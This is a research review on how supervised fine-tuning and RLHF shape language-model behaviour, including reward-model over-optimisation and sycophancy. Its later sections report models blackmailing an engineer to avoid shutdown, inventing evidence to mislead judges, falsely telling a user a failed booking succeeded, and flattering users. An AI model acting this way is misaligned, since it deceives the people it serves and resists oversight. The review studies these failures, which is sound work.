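Lampinen and colleagues are careful about how far their findings extend. Their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, the agents' inputs and outputs fitted the task exactly, and the demonstrations came from an expert who behaved almost perfectly. Training data were unlimited, so no agent saw the same episode twice. That resembles pretraining more than SFT, which often uses a few thousand examples. Every agent also had to be able to intervene at test time.

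*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why that last condition matters. Adults had to find out which of four objects switched on a machine. Some chose their own tests, while others watched a recording of someone else's. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of those who chose their tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. Only 12% succeeded in a third group, who planned tests but saw the results of another person's, so the benefit came from seeing the results of one's own tests.

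This advantage comes from acting while investigating a particular machine. Lampinen and colleagues' cloned agents had it, but they had not practised acting during training. The same study let six language models choose their own tests of the machine, and their results varied widely. GPT-5 worked out both the rule and the objects in 22 of 24 harder games, a higher rate than the average person's, while DeepSeek's chat model did so in one.

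Another condition is that the learner observes everything the expert acts on. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a test for whether a learner can match an expert even when some causes are unobserved. The test uses a diagram of what influences what, which someone has to supply. In a simulation that passed the test, ordinary behaviour cloning fell short of the expert, but a version that used the diagram matched the expert without any interaction.

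### Later tests with language models

Since 2023 other researchers have trained language models to copy good experimenters. Several used bandit problems, which test whether a learner tries things out sensibly but not whether it can work out how several variables are connected. The usual expert is an algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB). At step $t$ it chooses the arm $a$ with the highest value of

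$$\bar r_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the arm's average payout so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and $C$ sets how much it explores. The second term is a bonus for arms it knows little about. Because $\log t$ keeps growing, the bonus of a neglected arm eventually becomes large enough for the algorithm to try it again.

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su et al., 2024) fine-tuned a small Gemini model on UCB's choices. The fine-tuned model explored better than larger models without this training, and the skill carried over to other domains. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) compared SFT directly with reinforcement learning, using Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The SFT examples included UCB's arithmetic as well as its choices. The models trained on 50-step games and were tested on 300-step games. The table gives results for the larger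 model on the type of game it had trained on.

| Player | How often it chose the best arm | Games in which it abandoned the best arm by step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 63% | 0 of 64 |
| UCB | 81% | 3 of 64 |
| SFT on UCB's play | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| RL, rewarded with the payouts | 80% | 3 of 64 |
| RL, rewarded for agreeing with UCB | 86% | 6 of 64 |

So copying worked as well as learning from the payouts, even in games six times as long as those in training. All the trained models stopped choosing the best arm in a few games, which the untrained model never did, but the counts are too small to rank the methods. The model rewarded for agreeing with UCB had learned its own version of the formula, with $\log(N_a+1)$ in place of $\log t$. In this version, an arm's bonus does not grow while the arm goes unchosen, so after an unlucky start the model can ignore a good arm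 for the rest of the game.

The methods differed more on unfamiliar types of game. SFT was competitive on average, but a model trained only on payouts of 0 and 1 made basic arithmetic errors when payouts were negative. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning transfers more reliably. Their detailed results support this mainly for the model rewarded for agreeing with UCB, because the models trained on the game's own feedback were also erratic in new settings. The most robust method combined the model's own play with an expert's judgement of each move, much as DAgger does.

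Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, came closer to testing scientific method. In their game, a model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and proposes other triples to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers in increasing order" learns more from trying 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit that guess, than from a triple that does. The eleven language models tested often proposed only triples that fit their guess, and the models that did this more tended to find the rule less often. Prompts to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reason at length before answering.

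Jhaveri and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the behaviour these prompts had produced. The habit carried over to a task like Samiei and colleagues' machine, where the models looked for disconfirming evidence more often and succeeded more often. They also became better at correcting their own wrong answers in mathematics. This is good evidence that supervised training can teach a way of experimenting that works outside the training task, although the study did not compare supervised training with reinforcement learning.

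Agents in mid-2026 still struggled with harder problems. *CausalGame* (2026) has agents design experiments in 14 scenarios with hidden confounders, faulty measurements or biased samples. The best of 30 agents reached a survival rate of 68%, compared with 78–85% for the best possible strategies, and only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Many such agents have probably had both supervised and reward-based training, so the result suggests that the usual mixture does not yet produce reliable causal strategies, though it can't show which kind of training is responsible.

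### Training on reasons as well as actions

Lampinen and colleagues' work suggests that SFT might generalise better if the examples included explanations. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations, some on scores alone and others on scores with written explanations. The explanations reduced errors in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating task, and usually helped on datasets the model had not been trained on.

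The meaning of the explanations accounted for only part of this gain. When Shah and colleagues replaced the explanations with random words from the same vocabulary, the improvement was about 45% as large, averaged over seven test sets for one of the tasks. They suggest that the extra text acts as noise that prevents overfitting. Noise can't fully explain the results in the confounded object game, where agents followed whichever feature their explanations named, but its possible effect is a reason to include a random-word control in such studies.

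The most practical evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some of its models had behaved badly in fictional tests where they acted on their own with software tools. In one test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bad behaviour mostly to a gap in training. Most of the safety data for Claude 4 came from ordinary RLHF on chats without tools, and the good behaviour that RLHF taught did not generalise well to the new setting.

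To find a remedy, Kutasov and colleagues used SFT on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values and reasons (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
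| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

The first set of examples showed the right action every time, in situations very like the tests, but training on them helped little. Kutasov and colleagues had sampled the better responses by adding instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training, so the responses may have differed in more than their reasons. Even so, the advice examples are striking because the model only tells someone else what to do and why, yet after training on them it behaved better when it had to act itself. It also did better on a broader set of safety tests than models trained on the similar dilemmas. The quality of the advice was essential, since most of the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite, in which Claude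 revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

In a second method, even further from demonstration, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, in the same format as pretraining text. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The "why" in this work refers to reasons for acting, not cause and effect, so the work supports the claim that passive text can produce robust behaviour but does not bear on the claim about causal strategies.

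The study also does not show that SFT beats reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues chose SFT mainly because it was quick to experiment with, and they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. The choice of reward mattered. When they used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to select the SFT examples, the result was worse than the 15% in the table, apparently because that model rated conduct in these situations poorly. In a separate experiment, they followed the document training with reinforcement learning, and the improvement lasted and grew. They do not regard their methods as a replacement for good reinforcement learning, or expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward.

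## The view that RLHF mostly selects behaviour the model already has

In both earlier views, fine-tuning teaches a model something new, though they differ on how it should teach the model to behave well. A third view is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities, and RLHF changes how often the model uses each one. RLHF could then make a model use a good causal strategy far more reliably, but it could not teach the model a new one.

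### The best solution to the RLHF objective

The objective itself gives this view some mathematical support. For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$. Because $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward and the KL penalty combine into one sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

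The terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to one, but dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a set of probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the solution that DPO also relies on. With $\beta = 1$, four possible answers would change like this:

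| Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × $e^{r}$ | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 5 | 0.000148 | 0.000075 |

The last answer has by far the highest reward and becomes 75 times as likely, but the model would still give it only once in about 13,000 attempts.

In this example, the penalty limits the probability of the best answer. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the same formula would give that answer nearly all the probability, because each extra point of reward would multiply an answer's odds by about 485 million. In practice, sampling is the limit, because PPO adjusts the probabilities of answers the model has actually written and never calculates the formula. An answer's reward has no effect unless the model samples that answer, and a one-in-a-million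 answer has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in 100,000 samples.

The same limit applies to causal strategies. A model that always presses the button that worked last time never earns the reward for testing every button first, so training can't reinforce testing. Whether training can reinforce a strategy depends on the strategy's total probability across all the ways of wording it, so a strategy may be common enough to reinforce even when each exact answer is very rare. Lampinen and colleagues' agents didn't have to discover experimenting by chance, because an expert had shown them how to experiment.

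### Alignment with a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43%.

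The comparison doesn't isolate RLHF, because the models also differed in their pretraining. *LIMA* does show that a little SFT can produce good answers, including to unfamiliar requests. Of 20 answers to prompts unlike any in the training set, Zhou and colleagues rated 45% excellent and 20% failures, compared with 50% and 12% in their main sample of 50. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that tests of chat mostly reward changes of style and provide little evidence about reasoning.

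The hypothesis was also vague about what counts as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures superficiality by the length of the shortest program that, given access to the model, reaches a chosen score on a task. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph, raised one pretrained model to 72.2% on school maths problems. Without such a program, the pretrained models tested in the paper scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

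Reaching a pretrained model's best score could take a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte improved the score little. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easy to use, although the post-training data included practice material for the same tests. The measure is also limited to the program's length and leaves out the effort of finding it, so a short program may exist that reinforcement learning would never find.

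### What the starting model can do with more attempts

A more direct test is to give the starting model many attempts at problems that the trained model can solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should score higher at pass@1, and the starting model should catch up as the number of attempts $k$ grows.

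Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in RLVR for mathematics, programming and questions about images. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models usually overtook the trained ones. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and compares each one's reward with the group's average. On new problems of the same kind, the results were:

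| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, the starting model solved 23 given enough attempts, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses do not explain the starting model's higher count. Yue and colleagues checked its correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school maths test and found valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 problems it solved. Most of their experiments left out the KL penalty that RLHF uses, but adding a small one made pass@128, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, fall much further.

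By contrast, supervised training on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, improved results however many attempts the model was given. SFT can therefore add abilities that reward training alone did not, provided a stronger model is available to learn from. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. After training, the model solved 29 school maths problems that it had got wrong before, but the untrained version also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

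This is strong evidence that ordinary RLVR mainly makes the model find its existing solutions more often. Whether that counts as greater robustness depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a question once and couldn't pick the right answer out of 256 benefits a great deal when the success rate rises from 10% to 28%. The lower success rate at 256 attempts could matter more when conditions change and the model needs an approach that training has made rare.

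### Matching the strategy to the problem

Selection can also mean learning when to use each strategy. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studied this with arithmetic puzzles in which scrambled labels stood for the numbers. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. It used SFT to teach a small Qwen model to work forwards, backwards, or by either method at random.

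All three versions scored about 80% on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the mixed version, which could use both methods, reached at least 95%, while the forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%. The mixed version learned which method suited which puzzle, but neither of the others learned the method it lacked. This suggests that, for causal strategies, SFT could usefully demonstrate several ways to investigate a system, and reinforcement learning could then train the model to choose between them.

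Training a model to copy examples can also remove alternative ways of solving a problem. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) started with a model that could search a set of documents and trained it on the same 200 problems with either SFT or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They tested it on 100 questions that needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the starting model solved 77, the SFT model 73 and the GRPO model 81.

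Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. The evidence for this is weak. The reinforcement-learned model solved five questions that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. On a single attempt, the reinforcement-learned model did slightly worse than the starting model. The difference from SFT is more convincing, since the reinforcement-learned model solved nine questions that the SFT model missed, and missed only one that the SFT model solved. The SFT model tried about 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

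### Building new behaviour from old skills

Reinforcement learning might combine skills the model already has, even if it can't invent a skill from nothing. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models separate operations on strings of text without showing them any combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to apply one operation to the result of another, and this ability carried over to new settings. The researchers regard this as a new skill, since a model can know $f$ and $g$ without being able to compute $f(g(x))$.

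*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) used a similar task to find out when this works. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they change 48213 to 82134 and then to 12134. Qu trained three small models to perform each operation almost perfectly, gave examples of the two combined to some versions, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table shows how often the models solved new combined problems in one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

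| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Two models that had mastered both operations gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to reinforce. Gemma did succeed, but its training records show that it occasionally produced complete solutions, on 6 of the 2,000 training problems in 64 attempts each. A hundred worked examples combining the operations were enough for the other two models to start producing them too. Reinforcement learning then also raised Qwen3's success rate within 64 attempts from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make the model's frequent solutions more frequent.

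Other studies fit this account. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning failed, in almost all cases, on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to one fed into the other. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69%, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems. The training therefore has to include combinations, and the model has to solve at least a few of them. Park, Kaur and Arora found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) that models trained to reach a target number through arithmetic could also build formulas of shapes absent from training, though some shapes remained difficult.

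### Why repeated updates can go further

The formula for the best policy describes one ideal reweighting of the starting model, whereas real training takes many steps and draws fresh samples as the model changes. Suppose training reached the optimum in the four-answer example, then started again with the new model as its reference. The rare answer's probability would be 0.0075% after the first round, 0.29% after the second, 6.8% after the third and 61% after the fourth.

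A single round with $\beta = 0.25$ would have the same optimum as those four rounds. But a learner sampling only from the starting model would see the rare answer about once in a million samples, whereas the answer would make up about one in fifteen of the samples drawn for the fourth round. Repetition still helps only if the answer turns up early or something else makes it more likely.

Rewards on other problems can make a rare solution more likely, because all prompts share the same parameters. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, so that both appear once in a million attempts. If easier problems reward each step separately until the model takes it half the time, the full solution will appear in one attempt in four. A file of answers from the starting model would almost never contain it. This calculation assumes that the model can freely combine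 steps it learned separately, and Qu's two Qwen models show that this may not hold.

If every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no successful reasoning to learn from, and this happens most often on the hardest problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes training on problems in a planned order.

### Longer training and deliberate exploration

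Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argued that earlier studies stopped training too soon. They trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks, kept a KL penalty, and periodically replaced the reference model with the current one, similar to the repeated rounds above. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Yue and colleagues had stopped at 450 steps and left open whether much longer training would change their result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports a more modest version of the claim, in which short training mainly brings out abilities the model already has and sustained training can add small improvements in reasoning.

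The effect of RL may also depend on whether the model has already had SFT. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but RL applied after SFT only sharpened the existing distribution. Prior SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found only sharpening in maths models that had not had SFT.

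Another remedy is to reward a model for trying something different. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) added a bonus to GRPO for answers whose internal representations differed from those of other answers to the same problem. On the 2024 competition, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with plain GRPO did in 256. Given many attempts, the plain GRPO model solved fewer problems than the starting model, but the model trained with the bonus matched or beat the starting model. Its answers were also less likely under the starting model, which suggests that training did more than favour answers the starting model usually gave.

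In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) had the model write a short plan before acting. They sampled plans more randomly than actions, and sometimes showed the model a failed plan and asked for a better one. On a set of programming problems used in training, the starting model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. With a single attempt, the best ordinary reinforcement learning method solved 64% and strategy-guided exploration solved 73%.

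The trained model thus did better with a single attempt than the starting model did with 2,048, which is hard to explain as selection alone. After a failed attempt, the model could also see error messages and which tests its program had failed, not just a score. Acting and seeing the results may have helped, as supporters of active learning would expect.

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the result. A right-or-wrong check scores two wrong answers zero, whereas a reward model can score the better one higher. RLHF can therefore improve a strategy gradually before the model has ever carried it out fully. But exploration may also lead the model to answers that exploit the reward model's errors, and Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to prevent that.

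## The view that RLHF teaches a model to please its judge

Supporters of active training say that a model learns about cause and effect by acting and receiving the results. In RLHF, the only result it receives is a judge's score, so it learns which features of an answer cause a high score. This conclusion follows from the definitions. In Pearl's notation, the model gathers evidence about $P(\text{score} \mid do(\text{answer}))$, and a fact about medicine or careers can influence its training only through the score.

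How much this matters depends on the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is what developers really want, such as a correct answer.
- The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- The training reward is an automatic substitute for that person, usually a reward model.

The policy can exploit a gap between any two of the reward model's score, what people like, and what is correct. If the reward model wrongly predicts what people like, padding can get a high score even though readers dislike it. A persuasive wrong answer can get a high score even from a reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly, if people misjudge what is correct.

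### How preference data become confounded

A reward model learns from existing human comparisons, most of which were not made by changing one feature of an answer and keeping the rest the same. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore treats reward modelling as a causal inference problem and asks what must hold for the model's predictions to carry over to new prompts and answers. One requirement is that no hidden factor influences both the texts people compare and the choices they make. Another is overlap: the data must include some examples of each combination of features the model will later judge.

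Expertise is one such hidden factor. Experts and beginners ask different questions and prefer different answers, so a reward model trained on technical questions only from experts has little basis for predicting what a beginner would prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also count causal misidentification among the persistent problems. This happens when a reward model rewards a feature that merely accompanies what people like.

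Length shows how a policy could exploit such an error. Suppose that some answers in a data set come from careful writers and others from hurried ones. The careful answers are 300 words longer, and people prefer them 77% of the time purely because they are more accurate. A reward model that can't check accuracy can still fit these choices by adding 0.4 to the score for every extra 100 words, because the Bradley-Terry formula then gives

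$$\sigma(3 \times 0.4) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.2}} \approx 0.77$$

This reward model predicts people's choices well on new comparisons between the same two groups of writers. But if the policy adds 300 words of padding to a hurried answer, the model predicts that people will prefer the padded version 77% of the time, when they would be indifferent at best. A typical KL penalty does little to discourage the padding. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the padded answer against the plain one by $e^{1.2/0.05}$, or about 26 billion.

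*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality and the length of answers. The ordinary reward model rewarded length, although length had no effect on preferences in the simulation. A statistical adjustment for the confounding reduced that reward to about zero. The adjustment worked because the simulation's causal structure was known, which is rarely true of real preference data.

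Real readers sometimes want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects useful content, so a reward model that ignored length would also make mistakes.

### How optimisation exposes the reward model's errors

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in simulated robotics that an apparently accurate reward model can fail badly. For each of three tasks, they used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

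| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot earned a higher score for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because high speed coincided with high reward slightly more often than not in the data.

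Agents trained by behavioural cloning also suffer from causal confusion, and de Haan and colleagues corrected it by letting the agents act and collect reward from the real task. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the reward model was causally confused, and acting made the problem worse because it took the robot into situations where the reward model was wrong. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor guide to this failure. It stayed high when they added human-like noise to the preferences, even though the robots' performance collapsed.

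Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same problem in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the "gold" reward. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and a policy then optimised their scores. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

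$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. By the formula for best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it takes about 2.7 times the peak distance to lose the whole gain.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. In this set-up, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-N, so sampling from the changing model did not make the problem worse than selection alone.

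Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The shared cause is therefore more likely to be limited or misleading preference data than anything specific to PPO.

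More data helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, point out that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. If the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then even a policy that always found the best of those answers could gain at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$$

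over the average answer. A thousand comparisons give a ceiling of 3.9 standard deviations, and a million raise it only to 5.4. To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, although for the smallest reward model plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model and collected all the comparisons in advance, so the experiment leaves open how much a changing policy could gain from fresh ones.

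### What models have learned from human approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also teaches models to mislead real people. They took 7-billion-parameter models that had already been through SFT and trained them further with PPO. One task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge whether the outputs were correct, with a bonus for accurate judgments. Readers had three minutes per question, and programmers had ten.

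| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted after SFT | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

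Approval rose, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. After RLHF, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues used the oracle reward instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests the training reward caused these faults, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

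The size of these effects is in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither question-answering reward model was given the passage. The policy received an extract so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it. Under those conditions, training could reward little except plausible arguments.

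Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and giving the full passage to both policy and judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and they found no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the true reward no longer fell as the training reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model did not learn to answer correctly, but does not by itself explain why the true reward fell in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although about a third of its prompts had also been cut short.

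Wen and colleagues' study is good evidence that people accept more errors after RLHF in which the judge cannot check the answer, but a poor guide to how often this happens when the judge can. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in real products with feedback from users, which they distinguish from the paid evaluators' feedback used in standard RLHF.

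In the earlier paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected a Llama model's conversations with simulated users and trained it to favour those that earned a thumbs-up. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual good or bad ratings instead of comparisons between pairs of responses. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the tests, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

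In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions, encourage them and give everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference between this model and the original.

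The model had in effect learned a causal strategy, since it identified the kind of user and chose the answer that would produce approval. Some of the harmful behaviour also carried over to situations outside its training. Such robustness and causal skill are no advantage when the goal is wrong. However, the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF gives the model little chance to single out individuals, because the model usually knows nothing about the evaluator.

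On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI said, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

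The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes another passage in which OpenAI says that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, good results in trials with users persuaded OpenAI to release it. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from the episode how much the new reward contributed. The episode does suggest that rewards differ greatly in their effect on this behaviour, since OpenAI says that one restrained it and another encouraged it.

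### New errors or amplified ones

The clearest recent account of how RLHF increases sycophancy comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. For the best policy under the RLHF objective, their result amounts to

$$\text{odds of agreeing after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{correct}\big]}$$

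where the averages are over the starting model's answers. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction. The best policy then agrees 29% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and 65% with $\beta = 0.25$. A model that never agreed to begin with would still never agree, because multiplying zero odds leaves them at zero.

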